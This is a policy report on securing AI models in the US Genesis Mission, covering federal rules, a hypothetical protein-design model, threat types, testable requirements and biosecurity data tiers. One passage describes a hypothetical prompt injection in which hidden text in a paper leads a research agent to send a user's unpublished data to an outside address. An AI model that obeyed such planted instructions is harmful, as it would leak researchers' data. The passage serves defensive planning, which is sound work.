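# Secure-by-design requirements for AI models in government-funded science

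## What secure by design means for an AI model in publicly funded research

Secure by design is an approach to engineering in which a system's maker plans its security while designing it, builds the protection in, and takes responsibility for the result. Software makers have traditionally shipped products and left users to configure them safely or wait for a fix. Governments now apply the phrase to artificial intelligence (AI), including the models they connect to publicly funded supercomputers, scientific data and laboratory instruments. For these models, it means protecting them from the start against misuse, unauthorized access, and adversarial attacks, which are deliberate attempts to make a model fail or leak information.

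The main US example is the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025 and the Department of Energy (DOE) leads. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

### How the phrase reached AI policy

The current policy use of "secure by design" dates from April 2023, when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* with other US agencies and partners in six countries. The agencies objected that software makers left too much of the security burden to customers. Makers sold products with default passwords and the safer settings switched off, then issued "hardening guides" so that customers could fix the defects themselves. The agencies wanted products to arrive with their protections on, at no extra charge, and makers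 to explain the risk of loosening each one. A revised edition that October listed makers' responsibility for their customers' security as its first principle.

In November 2023 CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre applied the idea to AI in *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which agencies from 18 countries backed. The guidelines cover four stages of a system's life (design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance) and include attacks that ordinary software does not face, such as planting bad data in a training set. The two agencies also asked providers of AI components to take responsibility for users further down the supply chain, who often cannot see enough of a model to judge it.

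The White House used the phrase more narrowly in *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025. Its secure-by-design passage is about protecting the AI systems the government relies on, especially in national security, from "spurious or malicious inputs". Most of the recommended actions are for the defence and intelligence agencies.

So "secure by design" can mean a rule about who bears responsibility, a method for the whole life of a system, or resistance to hostile inputs. Someone who writes only that a research model "shall be secure by design" lets the builder choose the least demanding of these meanings. The broad reading suits a research model best. It applies CISA's rule of responsibility at every stage and to all the threats. None of the three documents by itself binds a university laboratory. Binding duties come from other sources, such as the executive order behind the Genesis Mission.

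### What a model consists of

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training produces the weights. A computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference means running the trained model on new inputs, and a single run takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training did.

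A model's weights hold nearly everything the training money bought, and they are an ordinary file. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, without the owner's filters and logs.

In an agent, a model (usually a language model, trained on text) chooses an action, and other software carries it out through a tool such as a job scheduler or a file system. The result goes back to the model, which chooses the next action. An error in a model's answer can do harm only when somebody acts on it, but an agent may already have acted before anyone notices the error.

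### The Genesis Mission platform in late 2026

The mission's technical core is the American Science and Security Platform. The Department of Energy, in *The Genesis Mission Platform*, describes it as a single discovery system that integrates computers, experimental facilities, data and production capabilities. (The page uses "SI" for "Super Intelligence", which is the department's new name for artificial intelligence, according to its *Getting Started for Genesis Mission Performers*.) A large part of the platform is the American Science Cloud. Its planners write in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The American Science Cloud for Transformational AI and Accelerated Discovery* that it "federates rather than centralizes". Machines and data stay at the laboratories that own them, and common rules on identity and policy let work move between sites. The cloud therefore has many entry points to secure,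 and different laboratories control them.

*Intro to AmSC for HEP* (Childers, 2026) reports that in May users could submit jobs remotely to the Department of Energy's supercomputing centres at Berkeley, Oak Ridge and Argonne through a common programming interface. *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (Department of Energy, 2026), a slide deck from March, sets out a timeline to 2033 that includes more systems, built in partnership with AMD, Nvidia and Oracle's cloud business.

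Few companies handle data on this scale. According to Childers, the DOE's accelerator-based user facilities hold exabytes of data, of which several petabytes are curated (an exabyte is a thousand petabytes, and a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The American Institute of Physics reports that researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory told Darío Gil, the Genesis Mission's director, that they had used 300 petabytes of collider data to work on one physics model. Most of the facilities' data still need work before a model can train on them. Gil says in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that laboratory teams have prepared hundreds of datasets so far.

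Researchers reach models through a gateway, which also provides tool servers that let a model call other software, according to the American Science Cloud's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)*. The models include language models and embedding models, which turn text into numbers for searching. Some come from industry, while others are openly available and run on DOE computers. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that the DOE showed the platform in a pre-recorded video at the July summit, and that the narrator promised access with "no waiting on procurement".

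Agents are the least finished part. A workflow diagram in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation* (2026) has separate agents for finding knowledge, forming hypotheses, designing experiments, setting up simulations and running a self-driving laboratory. According to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, the infrastructure planners want the platform to sustain hundreds of agents on long tasks in open, restricted and classified environments. But agentic workflows on the gateway were still "planned but not yet active" in the autumn of 2026. The mission is also funding research into the security of these systems. One funding topic listed in the Livermore slides covers the protection of model weights, the history of datasets and the chains of decisions in autonomous laboratories.

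Cindy Lee, writing for the Advanced Light Source, an X-ray facility in Berkeley, describes a project that spans 17 tomography beamlines at six light and neutron sources. These stations use X-rays or neutrons to image samples in three dimensions. Staff there already use the platform to transfer files and start the computing jobs that turn raw scans into images. The American Science Cloud team lists instrument control among the cloud's purposes, but many instruments need upgrading first, and Gil told FedScoop in November that that work was not yet done.

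The last part is the people. By October 2026 the first-year portfolio had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The teams belong to 369 institutions in all 50 states, according to a letter by Gil summarised in *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission* (2026). About 70 organisations have joined the mission's consortium, and industry has pledged $2.5 billion, partly in computing and model access. Some users can log in through a single sign-on with their home institution's account.

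These figures describe the mission, but the platform in daily use is much smaller. The American Science Cloud's *Getting Started* restricts access to first-phase award teams approved for the gateway. This helps anyone writing security requirements now, because a design is easier to change before thousands of people depend on it.

### An invented example: a protein model for 2,000 researchers

The calculations from here on use a hypothetical protein-sequence model built jointly by a university and a national laboratory. Proteins are chains of amino acids, which biologists write as strings of letters from an alphabet of twenty. After training on many of these strings, the model can estimate how plausible a new sequence is and propose sequences likely to have a desired property, such as working as an enzyme at high temperature.

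The model has 7 billion parameters, and each takes two bytes of storage:

7,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 14,000,000,000 bytes = 14 GB

A cheap memory stick can hold that. The two builders give 2,000 researchers at many institutions access to the model and to an agent that can read papers, submit computing jobs and propose instrument settings. The agent runs on a language model, because a protein-sequence model cannot read a paper.

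The example resembles real work. One of the awards that the DOE announced in October is for a project led by the University of Washington to build tools that predict and design functional enzymes.

### Three threats

Misuse is harmful use of a model by someone who has access to it. Suppose one of the 2,000 researchers, with a valid account and a plausible project, asks the protein model for variants of a toxin that would remain poisonous. The login and the model both work normally, and neither passwords nor disk encryption can detect that the researcher's purpose is harmful.

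Unauthorised access is the use, copying or alteration of a model, its data or its computers by someone without permission. A clear example is an intruder stealing a system administrator's credentials and copying the model's 14 GB file. The builders still have their model and may notice nothing, but they have lost control over who runs it.

In an adversarial attack, a stranger might post a paper online with hidden text telling any AI system that reads it to send the user's unpublished data to an outside address. The example agent finds the paper during a literature search and follows the instruction. The attacker has no account and never accesses the laboratory's network. The Department of Energy's *AI Security and Safety*, a guidance page for Genesis teams, says such a leak is possible when one workflow can read restricted data, takes in content the team does not control, and can communicate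 with the outside. It advises teams to remove one of the three, or to put an enforced control or a person between them.

The threats can overlap. A thief may steal weights to misuse them, and a malicious researcher may use adversarial inputs to get past a filter. They are still worth separating because the attacker's access differs (inside with permission, inside without it, or outside and only supplying material), and a measure that stops one may do nothing about another. Some incidents on the DOE's list need no attacker, such as a job that exceeds its cost limit or an incorrect result that influences a decision. Both deserve attention, but they become security matters only if someone can cause them deliberately.

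### What is different about research

CISA's rule is written for a maker and a customer, but in research these roles overlap. In the example, a university and a laboratory make the model together, other institutions own some of the computers, and users may retrain the model for their own purposes. A useful model can also easily stay in use after its award ends, and it is not obvious who repairs it then. First-phase Genesis awards run for nine months and pay $500,000 to $750,000, and the larger second-phase awards run for three years, according to the DOE's March slides. A requirement therefore has to specify who is responsible for each part and for how long.

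The users are also harder to know. Childers counts far more than 10,000 a year at the accelerator-based facilities alone, and many work elsewhere. In Lee's article, Dylan McReynolds, who leads the data platforms programme at the Advanced Light Source, gives the example of a Department of Agriculture scientist who scans samples in California, runs the computing in Illinois and makes the results available to agricultural researchers at large. This is normal science, but to a security officer at any one of those sites, much of it is activity by an outsider.

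Publicly funded research also involves sharing data. The Department of Energy's *Getting started for RFA Teams* offers award holders guidance on preparing their data for preservation and sharing. A bank can treat any large outflow of data as suspect, but a laboratory that did so would obstruct its own purpose. Its rules have to distinguish what should leave from what should not, and they have to cover outputs as well as inputs. The department's security guidance warns that code or summaries generated from controlled data may need the same handling as the data.

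Research networks also exist to move data in bulk. Globus, a transfer service, is available at thousands of institutions, including most DOE laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *Globus Reference Card* (2026). A link that carries 10 gigabits per second could transfer the example model's 14 GB (112 gigabits) in about 11 seconds. The model is roughly one 21-millionth the size of the 300 petabytes in the Brookhaven study, so an alarm set to catch unusually large transfers would probably miss the theft of the entire model.

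The most troublesome difference may be that people use scientific models where nobody yet knows the answer. Customers complain when a shopping site's model fails, but if somebody has tampered with a protein model so that it overrates a certain family of sequences, the output looks like a promising lead, and a team may spend months in the laboratory on it before suspecting anything but bad luck. A surprising result is not a reliable sign of tampering either, because researchers hope for surprising results. The DOE tells its teams to treat every model output as unverified and, for consequential work, to compare it with a trusted reference case or a method that does not use AI. Checking it against a second model is not enough, because two models can share the same error.

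## Finding the requirements that apply and making them testable

The university and the national laboratory that built the example protein model have different duties, even though they share one file of weights. Most federal security rules bind agencies, and an agency passes them on through the contracts and award agreements it signs. A project can find its duties by starting with the rules that bind DOE and tracing them to the contract or award agreement its own institution signed.

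### The executive order

President Trump created the Genesis Mission with Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). Its main security clause, Section 3(b), makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for running the platform in line with "applicable classification, supply chain security, and Federal cybersecurity standards and best practices". The clause adds no technical standard of its own, and "applicable" refers to rules that already exist.

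Section 5(c) covers outside collaborators such as universities and companies. The Secretary must set uniform cybersecurity standards and strict vetting procedures for collaborators who use the mission's datasets, models and computers. Neither task has a deadline, although many of the Secretary's other tasks do. The order encourages, but does not require, agencies that contribute data or infrastructure to take security measures suited to the risk.

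These clauses all address officials, and none puts a duty directly on a university or a company. Under section 7(c), the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court against the government. The order also does not mention misuse, adversarial attack or the phrase "secure by design". A contract that cited only the order would therefore contain no testable requirements.

### Federal security law and DOE's cybersecurity order

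The main law behind section 3(b) is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA). It requires agencies to protect their information systems in proportion to the harm a breach would cause, including systems that contractors and others run on their behalf. Under the method supplied by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency rates a system by the possible harm, selects security controls, puts them in place and has them assessed. A senior official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and authorise the system to operate.

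A security control is a single protective measure that someone can check. NIST's catalogue, Special Publication (SP) 800-53, contains more than a thousand controls and enhancements, many with blanks for the organisation to fill in. Enhancement AC-3(2), for instance, requires two people to approve certain actions, and the organisation decides which ones. The protein model's builders could write "copying the weights" in that blank. But NIST's standard starter sets, called baselines, leave this enhancement out, so a laboratory could meet its baseline in full and still let an administrator copy the 14 GB file alone.

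DOE applies this system through Order 205.1D, approved in April 2024 (Department of Energy, 2024). The order covers the department's own offices, and an attachment extends it to the contractors that manage and operate DOE sites, including those that run national laboratories. Officials can add equivalent terms to other contracts under which a company handles data for DOE. Offices must keep inventories of hardware and software and update a register of cybersecurity risks every quarter. They also need written agreements for connections between systems, which matter in the example because the university and the laboratory exchange data between their machines. People who log in to a DOE system must acknowledge that the government may monitor and record what they do.

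One of the order's aims is to delegate risk management "to the lowest appropriate level", and local managers may adapt controls to their own mission and threats. Two laboratories can therefore both comply while using different protections. That is sensible for a single site, but the Genesis platform moves work between sites, so a project cannot assume that its model will have the same protection at both laboratories. The project has to state a minimum level of protection for both.

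When DOE cancels an order, any of its requirements that are written into a contract stay in force until someone changes the contract. A laboratory may therefore have to follow an older edition than the one on DOE's website, and its contract shows which edition applies.

A university that does its own research on its own machines usually falls outside FISMA and Order 205.1D. It comes under them if it runs a system on DOE's behalf or signs a contract that includes their terms.

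### What the award adds

For most universities, the main document is the award agreement. By contrast, under the first Genesis funding call, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026; DE-FOA-0003612), a national laboratory receives its money through its existing contract, and none of the call's administrative provisions apply to the laboratory or its subcontractors. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) gives the same status to any other site with a management and operating contract.

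Universities and companies sign an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible alternative to an ordinary grant or purchase contract. DOE planned two non-negotiable versions. Under one, DOE pays when a team reaches a milestone, and under the other, it reimburses costs on terms similar to a grant's. Some of the call's provisions may not apply to members of the mission's consortium. The signed agreement therefore determines an award holder's duties, and the published call is only a guide to them.

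The Department of Energy's call contains 40 provisions, on matters from drones to logos, and none has cybersecurity as its heading. Several deal with security indirectly. Recipients may not spend project money on telecommunications equipment from Huawei or ZTE. Key researchers must certify that they have taken research-security training. Life scientists who order synthetic DNA must buy from suppliers that attest to following the government's 2024 screening framework. This last provision is a barrier to misuse of the protein model, because a toxin design does no physical harm until someone makes the molecule. But it applies to the DNA order and does not limit what the model will design.

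The general federal rules for awards, in Part 200 of Title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations, require recipients to take "reasonable cybersecurity" measures, a standard no easier to test than "secure". The call lists Part 200 among its governing regulations, but whether this duty carries over into an other transaction agreement depends on the agreement's wording, so a university should look for it there.

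The call does cover attacks on AI in Topic 20, a research topic that invites teams to develop defences against poisoning (planting bad data in a training set), backdoors (hidden faults that a chosen trigger sets off) and other attacks. Teams working on robustness under that topic must use benchmarks to show that a defence works and how much it reduces accuracy. The topic does not require this of teams using AI to study fusion or enzymes.

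The call's rules on data sharing and partners also affect how a project writes its security terms. Each team needs a data management plan, and the data behind its publications should be freely available when those publications appear. The plan must also explain any limits on sharing, including limits for security, so a project that wants to withhold sensitive data should say so there. DOE at first preferred each institution to apply separately, but on 17 April it began to very strongly encourage a single application in which the lead institution makes subawards. The lead must then write any security duties it expects its partners to meet into those subawards.

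### People, exports and controlled information

The Department of Energy (DOE) reviews every application for the risk that a foreign government could gain undue influence over the work. This research security review is separate from the scientific review. DOE says that it may ask for more information, require a person or institution to leave the project, or refuse the award, and that applicants cannot appeal. People who need DOE computers may also face individual vetting. After the award, a recipient who learns that a team member is, or is believed to be, in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" has five business days to notify DOE. Such programs include schemes in which a foreign state rewards researchers for handing over US-funded work. Investigators need not be US citizens, and foreign institutions may join a team but may not lead it.

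The Department of Energy's *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) shows what further terms might look like. Its appendix lists duties to correct disclosures about foreign connections within 15 business days and to give advance notice of certain events, including new investment linked to a country of concern and remote access to project equipment by an organisation from such a country. A request for information only gathers views, so these terms are not binding, but companies would benefit from checking whether they could meet them before applying.

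Research-security review examines people and institutions, so its result doesn't show whether a model is secure. A team can pass the review even if its model is easy to steal or fool.

Export-control law applies to laboratories, universities and companies, whatever the terms of their award. US rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so giving 2,000 researchers access to a model may count as an export even if no file crosses a border. The rules largely exempt fundamental research whose results the researchers intend to publish, and the Genesis call accepts only work with publishable results. That helps the protein project, but the exemption may not cover the model's weights if the builders publish their findings and keep the weights private. They need a written answer from an export-control officer.

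Controlled unclassified information is government information that is not secret but that a law or policy requires people to protect. These rules usually apply to a university or company through an agreement with an agency, and the usual standard is NIST SP 800-171, which is much shorter than SP 800-53. The Genesis call states that non-federal bodies face no restrictions on distributing such information. A project whose agreement imposes such restrictions should not rely on that statement.

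| Source of the duty | National laboratory | University | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14363 | Through DOE | Through DOE's terms | Through DOE's terms |
| FISMA and SP 800-53 | Yes, for systems it runs for DOE | Only for a system it runs on DOE's behalf | Only for a system it runs on DOE's behalf |
| DOE Order 205.1D | Yes, through its operating contract | Only through a contract | Only through a contract |
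| The call's administrative provisions | No | Yes, as its agreement carries them | Yes, with possible exceptions for consortium members |
| Research-security review | Yes, as an applicant | Yes | Yes |
| Export control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Controlled-information rules | Yes, through its contract | When an agreement requires it | When an agreement requires it |

These rules cover the three threats unevenly. They deal with unauthorised access in detail, at least at the laboratory, and with misuse mainly by vetting people and screening DNA orders. They contain very little about adversarial attacks on a model.

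### The complaint that the rules are not public

Two weeks after the order, Kara (2025) objected in *The Genesis Mission and the Future of AI-Enabled Research* that it had high-level security requirements but no public protocols for data access, the vetting of outside vendors, the ownership and licensing of intellectual property, or the conditions for classifying models derived from the mission's data. Without them, she argued, the mission would be open to misuse and would lose public trust. The law firm Morrison Foerster read the order similarly in *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, but expected DOE's guidance to supply the missing details.

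A university cannot budget for a standard it is not allowed to read. Executive orders rarely contain protocols, and publishing some protocols, such as the exact criteria for screening vendors, would help the people they are meant to catch. Those are fair reasons to leave protocols out of an order, but they become less convincing as time passes without a standard.

DOE has since filled some of the gaps. The March call sets out who owns inventions and what rights the government has in data, which in some cases can be protected from disclosure for up to five years. It also describes the research-security review, but not the threshold for failing it. DOE offers project teams practical guidance on data access, but warns that the guidance doesn't authorise any use of data or replace an institution's own rules. The call largely avoids the question of when a derived model should become classified,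 because it accepts only publishable research. None of the call's 40 provisions sets the uniform cybersecurity standard for outside collaborators that section 5(c) requires.

The order also required a plan within 120 days, by 24 March 2026, for bringing in datasets from universities, companies and other agencies "with appropriate risk-based cybersecurity measures". FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* described it beforehand as a cybersecurity strategy for the platform's data. The order does not require DOE to publish the plan. No copy comes up readily in a web search, though DOE may have issued it under another title or given it only to participants. Projects that contribute data should ask their DOE contact whether the plan sets conditions for that data.

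Some security work seems to be happening out of public view. Gil, the mission's director, told FedScoop that "from day one" everything had included a red team, which attacks a system with permission, and a blue team, which defends it. Slides from the Department of Energy (2026) list safety and security among the work of the consortium building the mission's models. Neither source gives a pass mark or a test result, so outsiders cannot tell from them how well the defences held.

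Tri-Valley CAREs, a campaign group that monitors Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, wants DOE and the laboratory to disclose the scope of their projects, the contractors involved and any links to classified or nuclear weapons programmes before the work goes ahead. The group is concerned with public oversight, and even full disclosure would not show a university which controls to install.

### NIST's AI drafts

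NIST has three projects that could supply much of the missing technical detail. The first, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), adapts the SP 800-53 controls to AI. An overlay is a selection of standard controls adjusted for one kind of system. NIST's August 2025 concept paper proposed overlays for generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The example project would need at least three of these, because it builds a predictive model and runs an agent.

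The Cyber AI Profile (NIST IR 8596), which NIST issued as a preliminary draft in December 2025, is broader. It relates AI to the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's general list of what an organisation's security programme should achieve. NIST's overlay for high-performance computing (SP 800-234), released as a public draft in 2025, adapts a standard security baseline to supercomputers, where ordinary security software can slow calculations.

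These documents change status, so a project should check each one on NIST's website before it signs anything. Even a final document binds a university only if DOE adopts it or a contract cites it. A contract can also cite a draft if both sides agree. The contract should give the version and date of each document it cites, because a clause requiring "current NIST guidance on AI" would let the builder's duties change whenever NIST changed its guidance, without either side agreeing to the new duties.

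### How the UK and the EU differ

In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary code of practice on AI cybersecurity, which became the basis for a standard from ETSI, a European standards body. The standard, EN 304 223, was ready by January 2026 and sets out 13 principles covering a system's life from design to disposal. It is closer to contract language than the US material is, because its provisions distinguish what an organisation "shall" do from what it "should" do. It remains voluntary until a law or contract adopts it.

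The code behind the standard is not meant for academics who build and test systems purely for research and will not deploy them. The protein model has 2,000 users at many institutions, so it is hard to argue that it has not been deployed. Its builders could reasonably use EN 304 223 as a checklist, whichever country they work in.

The EU's AI Act is law, but Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". If a company on the project used the protein model to design enzymes for sale, the exemption would be in doubt because research might no longer be the model's sole purpose. The Act's Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and lists data poisoning and manipulated inputs among the attacks to address. Even without the exemption, Article 15 would apply only to systems the Act classes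 as high-risk. A general protein-design tool is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, although a medical device built with it might be high-risk.

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 15 does not yet apply to those systems. Article 55, which already applies, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. In the example, that duty could fall on the company whose language model runs the agent, but it would not fall on the university.

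Article 15 is the most explicit of these legal texts about attacks on models, but like the others, it does not specify how to measure robustness. It requires "appropriate" robustness, so somebody still has to decide which tests to run and what result would count as a failure.

### From a principle to a test

A requirement is testable when two competent people who disagree about the project would still agree on whether the project meets it. The writer therefore has to name the asset to protect, the attacker to protect it from, the condition under which the protection must hold, the measure that separates a pass from a failure, the evidence needed to prove a pass, and the owner responsible for the result.

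"The model shall be robust and secure" specifies only one of the six, and that one is vague because "the model" could mean the weights, the service or the answers. The table replaces it with three requirements for the example model, one for each threat. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Theft of weights | Hazardous designs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | The 14 GB weights file and all backups | The model's ability to propose sequences | The model's predictions of protein stability |
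| Attacker | An outsider with one administrator's stolen credentials | A registered user who knows the field and may send 50 requests per session | Someone who can change up to three letters of an input sequence |
| Condition | Both builders' systems in normal operation, for five working days | The normal interface, with the agent available | 500 proteins with known stability, and 1,000 attack attempts on each |
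| Measure | No copy, whole or in parts, leaves the approved machines | No hazardous design in 299 test sessions | At least 90% of predictions stay correct, and accuracy on unaltered inputs falls by no more than 2 percentage points |
| Evidence | A report by outside testers, with system logs | Session records, scored by biosecurity reviewers outside the project | Test data and code that another team can rerun |
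| Owner | The laboratory's head of computing | The university's principal investigator | The leader of the modelling team |

The attacker is the easiest of the six to leave out and affects cost the most. Protecting the weights from a curious student is cheap, but neither builder may be able to protect them from a foreign intelligence service. RAND's security levels, which grade attackers by capability, help in choosing which attacker to specify.

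The measure for theft is whether copies of the model get out, because a thief can take the whole file in seconds, before anyone responds to an alarm. A system could meet a requirement to "detect" theft even if the thief kept the model.

The figure of 299 sessions comes from a short calculation. Suppose the safeguards really fail in 1% of sessions, and that the sessions are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in 299 of them is:

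0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 299 sessions would be just under 5%. A clean run of 299 therefore supports the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of 0.1% would take 2,995 clean sessions, so a stricter limit in a contract is also more expensive to test.

The test measures failures per session because attackers can try again. If the safeguards failed on 1% of single requests, a user who sent 50 independent requests would have a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, chance of getting through at least once. A supplier who reported the failure rate per request would make the service look much safer than it was. Even the rate per session applies only to attacks like those tested, and a real attacker may find a kind that the testers never tried.

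The condition in the third requirement sets a number of attempts because testers cannot try every variant. A protein of 300 letters has about 30 billion variants in which exactly three letters differ. Changing a letter can also change the protein's real stability, in which case the model ought to change its answer. The testers should therefore use only substitutions that experiments have shown to have little effect on stability, and the full requirement has to list them. The limit on lost accuracy follows the same reasoning as the DOE's research topic on AI attacks, because a defence has no value if it makes the model useless to scientists.

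The owner should be a named post, with an end date and a successor, since the model may outlast its award.

Each requirement should also cite the rule it comes from. At the laboratory, the requirement on theft can cite the operating contract, Order 205.1D and particular SP 800-53 controls. The university may have no equivalent, so the two builders need an agreement that applies the same requirement to every copy of the file. For hazardous designs and altered inputs, neither builder can cite a specific standard from the rules above. Requirements on these two risks will bind only if the builders write them into their own agreement or DOE writes them into the award. Whoever writes them will have to justify the numbers they contain.

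## Choosing a level of protection for the model

A requirement has to specify which attacker the model must withstand, and the builders of the protein model cannot do that until they know what the model would be worth to somebody else. Before choosing any defence, they can take four steps: list the assets; rate the harm if each one leaks, changes or disappears; rate what the model could help a malicious user do; and then choose the attacker to withstand.

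Suppose the builders are considering two versions of the model. The public version trains only on protein sequences from open databases. The controlled version starts from the same weights and trains further on a partner's unpublished laboratory measurements of how changes to certain virus proteins affect their function. Both versions are 14 GB.

### Listing the assets

The project's assets are the weights, the training data, the code, the queries researchers send, the results they get back, and the instruments the agent can reach.

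*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) explains that a model's weights, data and code partly substitute for one another. The code alone provides only an untrained model. With the code and training data, a competent person who has enough computing power can train an equivalent model, so keeping the weights private achieves little unless that computing is too expensive.

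For the protein model it isn't. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per parameter for each letter of training text. If the public version trains on a trillion amino-acid letters, counting repeats, the total is:

6 × 7,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 4.2 × 10²² operations

Retraining the model would take about 29,000 hours on a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, anyone with the code and the data could rebuild the weights for about $58,000, plus the wages of people with the skills to do it.

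Code is also hard to keep secret. The research organisation RAND focused on weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) partly because a model's design is small enough for an engineer to memorise and take elsewhere. Academic teams usually publish the design anyway.

Queries and results are easier to overlook. A query can reveal an unpublished idea, and a log of queries from 2,000 researchers would show a competitor where much of a field is heading. A collection can therefore need a higher rating than any single item in it. Judd (2026) likewise argues that pooling individually low-risk federal biological records gives attackers a single target and may let someone reconstruct characteristics of a pathogen that no single repository reveals.

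### Rating the harm

US federal agencies rate harm on a three-grade scale from NIST. "Low" means a limited effect, "moderate" a serious one, and "high" a severe or catastrophic one. Agencies rate the harm from disclosure, alteration and loss separately. The table gives illustrative ratings for the public version.

| Asset | Disclosure | Alteration | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Low: others could rebuild them | Moderate: months of wasted laboratory work | Low: backups exist |
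| Training data | Low: already public | Moderate: faults pass into the weights | Low: others hold copies |
| Code | Low: the team publishes it | Moderate: a hidden change affects every run | Low: copies exist |
| Queries | Moderate: they reveal unpublished ideas | Low | Low |
| Results | Moderate: a rival could publish first | Moderate: a false lead looks like a discovery | Moderate: repeating experiments is slow |
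| Instruments | Low: settings are rarely secret | High: bad settings could injure someone | Moderate: other teams lose their turn |

An agency normally gives a whole system the highest rating of anything in it. If the builders put everything on one system, public protein sequences would be rated "high" because of the instrument controls. The builders can avoid this by putting the instrument controls on a separate system with its own rating.

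### Rating what the model could help someone do

The harm table leaves out misuse by a user for whom the model works as intended. AI could add to that danger in two ways, according to a Lawfare interview about biological data. It could help novices do what experts already can, or it could let experts do more than they can now. A chatbot that explains laboratory methods mainly raises the first concern, and a specialised design model mainly raises the second.

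A capability evaluation tests for such help. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommended a procedure to DOE when it was planning an earlier AI programme (Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero, 2024, *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI for Science, Security*). The evaluators start from the outcomes they want to prevent, such as a pandemic, and work back to the capabilities that would make them possible. They set a measurable threshold for each capability, test the model, and apply protections according to how far it exceeds the threshold. They must set the threshold before the test, because a team with a finished model has a strong incentive to judge its score acceptable.

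The result also needs a comparison. Hanke and colleagues suggest controlled trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't. A third group using existing tools would show how much the model adds to them. Suppose each group has 50 people working on a harmless substitute task. Ten succeed without AI, 18 with tools anyone can download, and 20 with the new model. The model seems to raise the success rate by 4 percentage points over the existing tools, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −15 to +23, so the trial is too small to show that the model adds nothing. Narrowing the margin of error to 5 points either way would take about 720 people in each group.

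If evaluators compare each new model only with existing tools, a series of models could all pass even though each is slightly more dangerous than the last. Evaluators can guard against this by also comparing each model with what people can do without AI, or by always using the tools available on a fixed date as the baseline.

Testing a biological model directly may be dangerous. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* gives the example of designing a new virus with a model and then measuring its virulence, which would be too risky and too costly. Hanke and colleagues would rule out laboratory confirmation of pandemic-level capabilities and use safe substitutes, such as tests on a harmless pathogen. Substitutes leave some doubt about whether the model would perform similarly on dangerous pathogens. Detailed test results could also guide an attacker, so the builders would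 need to protect them too.

As an alternative, GovAI proposes that governments regularly review the published evidence on existing tools. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience did something similar for 57 leading biological tools, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. They rated 13 tools "red" (high concern) and 15 "amber" (needs individual follow-up). These were the most advanced tools, so the proportions may not hold for all biological models. A new model has no published evidence of its own, but its developers can look up the most similar tools. RAND is also developing a calculator that developers can use to rate their own models, though it will not certify that a model is safe.

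The builders should run their evaluation with the agent switched on. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, focuses on tools that help with design or experimental planning, especially when agents use them, and largely leaves out tools for benign classification or quality control. A protein model that only proposes sequences needs a skilled user, but an agent might supply some of the skill a user lacks. Hanke and colleagues also want evaluators to consider a model together with other models and automated laboratories. They warn that few people can judge the results, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. The university benefits here from having a national laboratory as its partner.

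### Sorting data and models by hazard

Full evaluations are slow and expensive, so several groups have proposed sorting data or models into hazard tiers by simpler signs. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which are unrelated to the biosafety levels of physical laboratories.

| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Proposed access |
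|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Users with accredited identities |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect people | Approval of the use |
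| BDL-4 | Enhanced forms of such traits, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

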